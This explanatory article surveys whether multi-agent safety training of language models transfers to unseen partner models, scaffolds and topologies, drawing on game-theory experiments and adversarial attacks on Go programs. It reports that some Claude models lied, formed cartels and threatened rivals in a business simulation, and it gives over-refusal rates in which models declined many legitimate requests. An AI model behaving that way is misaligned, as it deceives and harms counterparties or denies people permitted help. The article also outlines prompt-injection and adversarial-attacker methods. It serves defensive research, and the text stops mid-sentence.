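# Transfer of multi-agent safety training to unseen partner models and architectures

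## What it means for safety training to transfer

Developers now train language models to stay safe while other models attack them, give them instructions or share work with them. That training transfers if the trained model is as safe with new models as it is with the ones used in training. Developers can't assume it will, because they choose the models used in training but usually can't control which ones the trained model encounters later.

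*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) trained one model to complete tasks with software tools while a second model learned to set traps in those tasks. Both began as Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and a larger Qwen model judged the results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the trap-setting model's starter examples, but all the other models were Qwen models. After training, the trap-setting model succeeded against the original Qwen3-8B in about 93% of attempts and against the trained version in about 50%.

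Now suppose that a manufacturer uses the trained model to buy parts from suppliers whose agents run on models from Google, Meta or OpenAI. (An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, as well as writing text.) Agents from different vendors already work together through the Agent2Agent standard, which lets them find each other and hand over tasks. Over 150 organizations back the standard, and *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that it runs in production in supply chains and financial services. The manufacturer would like to know whether 50% is still the right figure, or whether it should be 20% or 90%, but the experiment's results aren't enough to determine this.

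Wang and colleagues also report somewhat encouraging results on four public test sets with attacks that their own trap-setter had not written. Their model improved on all four, and on one of them, Agent-SafetyBench, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 49% to 18%. But these are prepared tasks in which the model doesn't interact with another developer's agent, and the team leaves systems of several cooperating agents to future work.

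The defender is the model in training. An attacker is a model that someone has trained or prompted to make the defender behave unsafely. A partner is any model that exchanges messages with the defender, hostile or not, so the suppliers' agents are partners even if they are all honest. A family is a group of models that share a developer and a line of pretrained weights, such as Qwen or Llama. The subject has also gained practical relevance, because three prominent security incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved several agents acting together, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

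### How a defender learns

A language model is first trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a large untuned model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the name, then continues with scraps of web text. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it on example conversations, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it produces replies like those in the examples. The simplest refusal training adds harmful requests to the examples and pairs each with a refusal.

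Developers normally compute the training error only on the model's own replies, so a partner's words serve as context. This matters for transfer because the defender learns what to write after certain kinds of text, and the choice of examples and partners determines which kinds it encounters in training.

In reinforcement learning, the defender attempts a task several times without a model answer to copy, a judge scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge can be a program that checks the outcome, a model fitted to human preferences, or a language model following written instructions. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the judge gives +1 if the defender stayed safe and −1 if it did not, then another +1 or −1 for whether it did the legitimate part of the job. A defender scores 2 if it does the job and avoids the trap, and 0 if it either refuses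 the whole task or does the job but falls into the trap. If the entire request is harmful, refusing scores 2. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average score on it.

Three of the six attack classes in that experiment are prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with what its user or developer wants. The user supplies the text in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection it is in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email, a tool's output or a message from another agent.

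### What sits between two models

Models exchange messages through a scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. The scaffold is the software around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools and passes on its messages. The same weights can run in many different scaffolds, and a scaffold's developers may not be the people who trained the model.

The scaffold also has to flatten a conversation into a single string, because that is all a language model takes in. It uses special tokens called role tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. These tokens differ between model families, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists distinct sets for Qwen, Phi, Gemma and gpt-oss. Gemma-3's template has no tool role, so it drops a tool's message from the prompt, and it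 turns a system message into a user message. None of the usual roles means "an agent that belongs to another company", so whoever writes the scaffold has to decide whether to enter a supplier's offer as a user's message or as a tool's output. The defender may treat the two quite differently.

Systems with more than two agents also differ in their communication topology, which is the pattern of who can write to whom. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, every agent exchanges messages with a central one. In a tree, managers have subordinates, who may have subordinates of their own. In a complete graph, every agent can write to every other. Five agents have four links in a chain and ten in a complete graph, so a bad message has many more ways to travel in the complete graph.

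Researchers who write about transfer across "architectures" usually mean system design, which includes the scaffold and the topology. Sometimes they mean the design of the neural network, such as whether it uses all of its weights or only a selected part to process each token. The two are easy to confuse but largely unrelated. For example, a team can swap a Qwen agent for a Llama agent without changing the system design.

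### Four ways a deployment can be new

The most obvious difference from training is a new partner model. It may be a later version of a family seen in training or belong to a different family, as when a defender trained with Qwen models interacts with a supplier's agent built on Llama. Wang and colleagues found that training an attacker against a Qwen defender raised its success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5. This is evidence that the attack transfers between families. Testing whether the defence also transfers requires an attacker from outside the defender's training family.

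The message format and scaffold can change while every model stays the same. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, 2026) put GPT-5.2 inside several scaffolds for scientific work without changing its weights. On its own, the model complied with 2% of plainly harmful chemistry requests. It complied with 20% and 24% in two of the scaffolds, and no more than 2% in another. The requests came from a user rather than a partner model, but a defender that interacts with partners through a new scaffold is exposed to the same kind of shift.

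A change of topology can put the defender downstream of agents it did not previously receive messages from. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) tested a chain of agents by replacing one at a time with a copy that lacked safety training. Replacing the Solver agent raised the chain's rate of harmful output from 17.61% to 42.77%, more than any other single replacement. In a hierarchy of agents, replacing the Synthesizer did the most damage. These systems had no multi-agent training, so the results show which positions are most dangerous, but not whether a trained defence would still work when the most dangerous position changes.

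Training a model to deal with hostile partners can also lead to unwanted behaviour when the task changes. Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist adversarial agents, and in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses, Claude then lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anderson adds that Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the resistance training alone.

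Real deployments tend to change several of these at once. The parts-buying model would face Llama instead of Qwen, receive offers through a protocol it has not seen, perhaps deal with suppliers through a broker's agent, and also haggle over prices. If it then did something unsafe, nobody could tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

### Why the training might not carry over

Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and more than one rule can produce the right outcome on the training set. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts a model that ignores a command because it recognizes the text as tool output with one that ignores it because it resembles known attacks, and finds that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its role tag. The two rules may earn identical scores during training but lead to different behavior when an unfamiliar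 partner phrases things differently.

A defender may thus learn the surface features of its opponent's text. Every model has habits of wording, length and layout, and a defender that faces only one opponent can do well by refusing any text that shows them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found something similar in a version of GPT-3.5 trained against prompt injection. They inserted a sentence lifting the model's restrictions into either the user's message, where it should carry no authority over the system's rules, or the system's own instructions. Training made the model less sensitive to which of the two the sentence came from. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system's instructions, compared with 100% and 74% without the training.

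Coverage is a separate worry, because a defender practises only against the attacks its training opponent produces. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset. A low attack success rate in training can hide this problem. Suppose a hypothetical defender gives way to 5% of type A attacks and 80% of type B attacks, and its training opponent uses type B one time in fifty. The measured success rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80%, or 6.5%. A new attacker that uses both types equally succeeds 42.5% of the time, even though the defender handles each type as well as it did before.

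The defender may also rely on a format that later changes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the user's text as material to process and never as instructions. It did so every time on one kind of test, but its success rate fell below 50% when the researchers put a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction. The model had learned to obey whatever was closest to the beginning of the prompt. Scaffold authors often begin prompts with such sentences. More varied training data reduced the problem, though the researchers regard this as fixing one shortcut at a time.

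These experiments tested single models without partners, and they make failure with unfamiliar partners plausible but not certain. Other evidence suggests that safety training may transfer. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning from human preferences generalizes across domains far better than imitation of examples does. *AgentSafeEvo* also reports gains on outside test sets, which would be odd if its defender had learned only the patterns of one opponent.

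### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety in this work is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the unsafe outcome. Papers count attempts differently. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) measures the fraction of injection attempts in which the agent follows the injected instruction. For single requests, Lee and colleagues sample three replies and count a success if any of them is harmful. If each try succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, the same defender has an ASR of 10% when one reply is sampled and about 27% (1 − 0.9³) when three are.

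A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero with both familiar and unseen partners. By this measure its training transfers perfectly, but the model is useless, so researchers must also report over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests. In the social-engineering tests of *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 14.3% against MiniMax-M3, but the models refused 32.1% and 51.2% of legitimate requests, respectively, even though a check had confirmed that the requests were genuine. GPT-5.4 was the most attack-resistant base model in the main tests of *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), but it refused 45% of legitimate requests in Chinese, and 55% after defensive instructions were added to its prompt.

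Over-refusal can also depend on a model's partners, so both ASR and over-refusal should be measured with training partners and with unseen ones. Suppose a defender has an ASR of 10% and over-refusal of 5% with its training partners, and an ASR of 8% and over-refusal of 40% with unseen partners. Its ASR is slightly lower with unseen partners because it has learned to refuse unfamiliar models. The manufacturer using it would turn away many legitimate offers from honest suppliers.

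## Why agents trained together can fail with strangers

Game-playing programs had a transfer problem years before language-model agents did, and it is easier to study in games because every match ends with a score. Many of these programs learn by self-play, in which a model, or a set of models trained together, supplies its own opponents or partners. Researchers then test these agents with new partners or opponents through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner at the first meeting, without further training. How well self-play prepares an agent for strangers depends, at least in theory, on whether the stranger is a teammate or an opponent, and a language model that deals with other companies' agents will meet both.

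### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple game in which self-play goes wrong. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Suppose one player chooses lever i with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ. Their expected reward is

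p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₉q₉ + 0.9 p₁₀q₁₀.

For the first player, the benefit of choosing lever 4 more often is proportional to q₄, the probability that the partner chooses it too. When training starts, the probabilities are nearly equal and differ only by chance. Whichever lever is slightly more likely earns a little more, so both players choose it more often, and then it earns more still. Eventually they always choose the same 1-point lever and get a perfect score. But nothing in the game favours lever 4 over lever 7, so a second run with different random numbers could just as easily settle on any of the nine 1-point levers.

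When players from different runs are paired, they match about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds, the numbers that fix each run's random choices. The self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

A player who expects a stranger should choose the lever that pays 0.9, although training for the highest team score would never select it. The other nine levers are indistinguishable, so the player can only choose the odd one with some probability p and divide the remaining probability evenly among the rest. If the partner reasons in the same way, the expected reward is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 0.11 when p = 0 and 0.9 when p = 1, and the curve bends upward, so nothing in between beats 0.9. The lower payoff helps the players by making one lever distinguishable.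 If all ten levers paid 1, two strangers could expect only 0.1.

This assumes that the stranger reasons the same way. If the partner has settled on a 1-point lever, choosing the 0.9 lever earns nothing. Suppose a share s of strangers choose the 0.9 lever and the rest are equally likely to choose any of the other nine. Then the 0.9 lever earns 0.9s on average and each of the others earns (1 − s)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better once s is above about 11%. Hu and colleagues assume that everyone's agents are built to work with strangers, but a manufacturer can't assume this about its suppliers' agents.

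### Self-play agents in Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so a colour hint can come to mean almost anything if the players learn the same meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a standard self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. Leaving out the worst agent raised the 2.52 average only to 3.02. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

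Training methods with nearly equal self-play scores can have very different cross-play scores. When the researchers added a side task, in which agents also predicted whether each card was playable, the self-play score barely changed, at 24.09, but the cross-play score rose to 17.65.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play with the bots. With a leading self-play bot, people averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The same bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so that score was a poor guide to how it would do with people. The same players averaged 15.75 with a bot trained by Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, so their own skill doesn't explain the low score. The sample is small, but each deck was used once with each bot, and the Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks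 and worse on three.

Coordination gets harder as more of the partners are strangers. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with Other-Play averaged 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 when all three came from different training runs. Three different agents were a harder test than two copies of one agent and one copy of another.

It is less clear how much the strangers' programming matters. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of the same Other-Play training program for a cooperative game called Yokai, and kept the 11 that produced competent agents. Agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so the coding differences had no measurable effect. But Other-Play already removes many of the conventions that cause trouble,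 and every version used the same learning algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary self-play or partners trained in a completely different way.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found similar failures in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a model that imitated recorded human players. They tested both with a stand-in for a human, a second imitation model built from different recordings. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match an agent that only copied human play. The stand-in's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent that had trained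 with the stand-in did much better.

The self-play agents had learned mundane conventions. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, the convention was for everyone to walk around the counter in the same direction, and the agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in the second kitchen, the self-play convention worked well in 50% of the situations where the right move depended on the convention. Newer agents still have this problem, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) shows members of a single trained population behaving differently in the same kitchen situation.

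Carroll and colleagues also ran their test with 60 people. The agents trained with a human model earned significantly more than the self-play agents (p = 0.01), though the difference was smaller than in simulation. People learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, but the imitation model couldn't. The researchers left out games in which people weren't trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

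### Why opponents should be easier than partners

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, even though the programs had never trained with the people they faced. A theorem about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, partly explains this success.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The first player wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two training runs reach equilibria (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the first player from run 1 then plays against the second player from run 2.

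- Since y₁ is a best reply to x₁, the second player can't lower u by switching to y₂. So u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂).
- Since x₂ is a best reply to y₂, the first player can't raise u by switching to x₁. So u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂).

Together these give u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂). Swapping the labels of the runs gives u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁). All four numbers are therefore equal, and their common value v is the value of the game.

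The mismatched pair (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium, because no strategy earns the first player more than v against y₂, and no opposing strategy holds x₁ below v. So players can exchange strategies from different runs without loss, and the first player can even choose between x₁ and x₂ at random. More importantly for safety, x₁ earns at least v on average against every possible opponent.

In the lever game, the proof fails at its first step because both players want u to be high. If y₁ is a best reply to x₁, switching from y₁ to y₂ can only lower u or leave it the same. "Both choose lever 4" and "both choose lever 7" are equilibria with a payoff of 1, but if one player follows the first and the other follows the second, the payoff is 0.

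Carroll and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects to earn 3 but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake. A player who has prepared for the worst can only gain from an opponent's mistakes, but a teammate's mistakes hurt both players.

The difference also affects how to choose training material. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of picking practice kitchens for Overcooked agents. The first, borrowed from work on competitive games, favoured kitchens where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The second favoured kitchens where the team's score was simply low, and it produced better teamwork with a simulated human in all five unseen kitchens.

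An equilibrium strategy has limits even in a zero-sum game. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for a chess variant in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro aims for equilibrium play and doesn't model its opponent, so it may miss easier ways to beat a weak player. An equilibrium strategy can also lose individual games, because the theorem guarantees only an average result. Obscuro occasionally plays an opening that loses in two moves if its opponent happens to make the right ones.

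This is encouraging for safety training, because developers can make the contest between attacker and defender zero-sum, as in *AgentSafeEvo*. If such training reached an equilibrium, the defender would keep its average score against attackers from any model family. This holds only if the new attacker is limited to the kinds of moves that the training game allowed, and it is useful only if v is high enough to be acceptable. The bigger question is whether training gets anywhere near an equilibrium.

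### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak attackers

Go is a good test of whether agents trained by self-play can fail against unfamiliar opponents. It is a two-player zero-sum game with fixed rules, and self-play programs have been far better than people at it for years. If the two sides take turns going first, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half of its games on average against any opponent.

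*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attackers learned only from their own moves, and could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

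But repeating the training against the patched program produced another attacker with a different approach. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the patch at 4,096 visits per move. (Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and 4,096 makes KataGo much stronger than any human.) It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays badly, and amateurs beat it.

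So KataGo was far from an equilibrium. Game theorists measure this distance by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more than v the best possible opponent can win against it. The attacker won 97% of games and v corresponds to a 50% win rate, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

The attack on KataGo transferred to other Go programs, but how well depended on who carried it out. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, so it kept mispredicting their replies. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time and also beat Leela Zero. The programs shared the weakness, but an attacker fitted closely to KataGo mostly failed to exploit it in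 the others. Similarly, a language-model attacker may do badly against a new defender because the attack doesn't fit that defender, rather than because the defender is safe.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions with rings. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a later network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

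Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on ring positions for longer. They also trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the latest version of the other. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives their results, with those of Wang, Gleave and colleagues in the first two rows.

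| Program under attack | Attacker's method | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practised on rings | Unneeded gift of stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practised on rings | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practised on rings | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
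| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Attackers generally needed more computing power to succeed, and more search often reduced their win rates. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on the research institute FAR.AI's website, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network searched 65,536 positions. But every defended program lost to an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The nine-round version of KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against more than 95% of the time, so a developer who saw only the training results would have thought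 the problem nearly solved. The separately trained attacker then won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.

Most of the new attacks were also variations on the old one, with a different size of ring or a different shape of stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a person, but KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on without learning a general rule about rings.

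Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network's design didn't cause the weakness and suggest self-play as a likely cause. A program that faces only copies of itself may rarely see positions that its own style avoids. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and didn't test it directly. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated chance of the attack succeeding was 70.44% for a convolutional network and 23.91% for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The convolutional network's result suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Strong human players seldom build large rings either, so the common factor may be training games that contain too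 few of them. The mixed network's lower figure suggests that design matters somewhat, though Ju and colleagues used recorded games and didn't train a new attacker against their network.

KataGo switched to transformer networks in August 2026. They are stronger than the old ones, but KataGo's training site bases its ratings on games between KataGo networks. The 2022 network passed the same kind of test before it lost 97% of its games to a program that amateurs can beat.

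### Failures that better training could fix

In the lever game, each pair already has the best possible score, so more training together wouldn't change which lever it chooses. The Hanabi agents also had little left to gain, scoring almost 24 of 25 points in self-play, so arbitrary conventions are by far the best explanation of their cross-play scores. The cause is less clear in Overcooked, where Carroll and colleagues consider whether their self-play agents had seen too few situations. They think this is unlikely, because agents trained in a small population and agents that planned their moves also did badly with the simulated human, but they don't rule it out.

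The Go programs lost for a different reason. Their training had stopped far from an equilibrium strategy, which would have resisted every one of these attackers. More self-play can bring a program closer to equilibrium. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, at several points in its training. These opponents easily beat an early version but had more and more trouble with later ones. But KataGo had already used more than 15,000 GPU-days when it lost to the ring attack, so the opponents and positions included in training matter as well as the amount.

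A defender can have both problems. If a new attacker defeats it, training against more and better attackers is reasonable, though the Go results suggest that this may take a great many. If the defender misreads an honest supplier's message because its training partners wrote differently, more practice with the same partners won't help and may strengthen the habit.

Bargaining belongs to neither category, because buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and self-play can teach an agent to do so. But people often reject offers they consider unfair, so an agent that has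 learned to offer its partner a penny may get nothing, even if it is playing a perfect equilibrium.

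## Choosing what to hold out and how to score it

KataGo's wins against the attackers it trained against did not predict its loss to a new one. To find out how a defender handles unfamiliar partners, its developer has to use some partners, called held-out partners, only for testing.

### Fixing the test before training

The developer should choose the held-out partners before training starts, because training involves decisions such as when to stop and which settings to keep. A developer who bases these decisions on results with the held-out partners is fitting the defender to them, even if the defender never trains on their messages.

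Suppose a training run saves 20 versions of a defender, and a held-out attacker would succeed against each of them 10% of the time. The developer tries 100 independent attacks on each version and keeps the one with the fewest successful attacks. By luck alone, that version will have about 5 successful attacks against it on average, so its measured rate will be about half the true rate.

Researchers who test whether image classifiers work on new kinds of images have run into this problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) says that choosing a model by its accuracy on the test domain is not a valid way to run a benchmark. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), special training methods lost most of their gains on Colored MNIST, a benchmark of tinted handwritten digits, once researchers stopped using the test data to choose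 the model.

The developer can avoid this by setting aside some validation partners for choosing between versions and using the held-out partners only for the final test. If there are too few partners for that, the developer can train several defenders with the same settings, leaving a different training partner out of each run, and test each defender with the partner left out of its run. The average result is a guide to which settings work with unseen partners.

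*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested game-playing agents with populations of partners that were built in advance and never used to train those agents. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that AI companies publish their sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. For a defender, this would mean listing the partners, the number of attacks and the attack success rate that would block release.

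### From new checkpoints to new tasks

The table lists what a developer can hold out, from the weakest test to the strongest. Each row also includes the changes in the rows above it.

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A version of the training attacker saved at another point in its training | Most of the attacker's habits |
| Size | A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after training with a 7-billion one | The family's data and style |
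| Family | A Llama model after training with Qwen models | Format, topology and tasks |
| Message format | Offers that arrive as tool outputs instead of user messages | Topology and tasks |
| Topology | Offers that come through a broker's agent | Tasks |
| Task | Negotiating a lease after training on parts orders | Only general rules of safe behaviour |

The last three rows are in this order only because their changes are cumulative. A new message format on its own could be harder or easier for a defender than a new model family.

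There is better evidence for the order of the first three. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from larger models, then had large models judge the students' answers. Judges favoured students trained on text from models related to the judge. The researchers measured this bias as how far a judge's win rate for a related student exceeded that student's average across two judges. It was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 19.3% when the judge and the writer were parent and child, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series and 2.8% when they belonged to different series of one family. These were judgements of quality, so they don't show how attacks transfer, but they suggest that related models share habits that another model can pick up, and that the similarity weakens as models become more distantly related.

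A fine-tuned copy of a training partner is a poor choice of held-out partner because it keeps many of its parent's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attacks developed on a model work better on models fine-tuned from it than attacks developed on unrelated models do.

### The cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix has one row for each training run and one column for each partner. Each cell holds the average score when the agent from that run meets that partner. If every run also produces a partner, the matrix is square and its diagonal holds the scores of pairs that trained together.

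Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used such a matrix to measure how much agents depend on their training partners. They repeated the same two-player training with different random seeds, then had player 1 from each run play 100 games with player 2 from every run. If D is the mean score on the diagonal and O is the mean score off it, the joint policy correlation loss is

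(D − O) / D.

This is the fraction of its usual score that a pair loses when the players come from different runs. In Laser Tag, two agents with a limited view of a small map earn a point each time they hit the other twice with a beam of light. On the simplest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was just over 60% on a larger map and 71.7% on the largest, where the agents could see less of the game. In two games that required little coordination, the loss was 0.3% for collecting apples and 2.2% for walking to a destination.

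Lanctot and colleagues add up both players' rewards, but when one player is an attacker, its success is the defender's failure, so each cell should contain only the defender's result. The measured loss also depends on whether the score counts safe or unsafe outcomes. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on the diagonal and 20% off it. If the score counts safe outcomes, it falls from 95% to 80%, a proportional loss of only 15.8%, even though attacks succeed four times as often.

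*MAGIC* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together and reports results for two attackers against five defenders. The trained attacker's advantage over an untrained one largely disappeared against the defender it had trained with. The researchers think this defender had adapted to the way that attacker rewrites harmful requests. The defender also resisted the untrained attacker well, but that attacker was the same Qwen model that the defender started from. An attacker from a separate training run, preferably from another model family, would be a harder test.

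### The transfer gap and the surviving gain

The transfer gap is the difference between a safety score with training partners and the same score with held-out ones. Let B be the attack success rate before safety training and A the rate after it. In percentage points,

transfer gap = A(held-out) − A(training).

The gap alone can mislead if the held-out attackers are weak. Suppose training reduces the success rate of the training attackers from 50% to 10%, and that of the held-out attackers from 12% to 10%. The transfer gap is zero, but the defender has learned almost nothing that helps against the held-out attackers. A second measure, the share of the safety gain that survives, takes the starting rates into account:

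surviving share = [B(held-out) − A(held-out)] / [B(training) − A(training)].

Here it is 2/40, or 5%.

The matrix below uses invented attack success rates for two defenders that started from the same model.

| | Qwen attacker 1 (training) | Qwen attacker 2 (training) | Llama attacker (held out) | Gemma attacker (held out) | Mistral attacker (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 45% | 45% | 35% | 40% |
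| Run 1 | 11% | 9% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Run 2 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 40% |

Before training, the average is 50% for the training attackers and 40% for the held-out ones. After either run, the averages are 10% and 16%. Both defenders therefore have a transfer gap of 6 points and a surviving share of 24/40, or 60%.

But Run 1 gives moderate protection against every held-out attacker, while Run 2 gives excellent protection against two of them and is no better than the original model against the Mistral attacker. A manufacturer with a supplier that uses Mistral would get no benefit from Run 2's training, and this could not be seen from the averages. Developers should therefore report every column, or at least the worst one. They should also fill in a second matrix for over-refusal.

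The surviving share is unreliable when the training attackers' success rate falls only slightly, because the denominator is then small and a little noise can change the result a lot. Plaut (2026) gives the same warning in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* about a similar ratio, the share of a safety improvement that remains after further training for helpfulness. That ratio averaged 84%, but for one model it was 105%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 138%, so the excess over 100% may be noise.

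The share also has a maximum. In the example with weak attackers, it couldn't have exceeded 12/40, or 30%, even if the held-out attackers had stopped succeeding. Developers can reduce this problem by testing candidate attackers on the untrained defender and holding out some that often succeed. Kaur makes a related argument for trying an attack procedure on a model known to be unsafe. If the procedure fails there too, its failure against a new model is no evidence of safety.

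### How many attacks and how many partners

Developers often want to know whether an attack success rate of 5% with training partners has risen to 10% with held-out ones. If the attempts are independent, the number needed in each group is about

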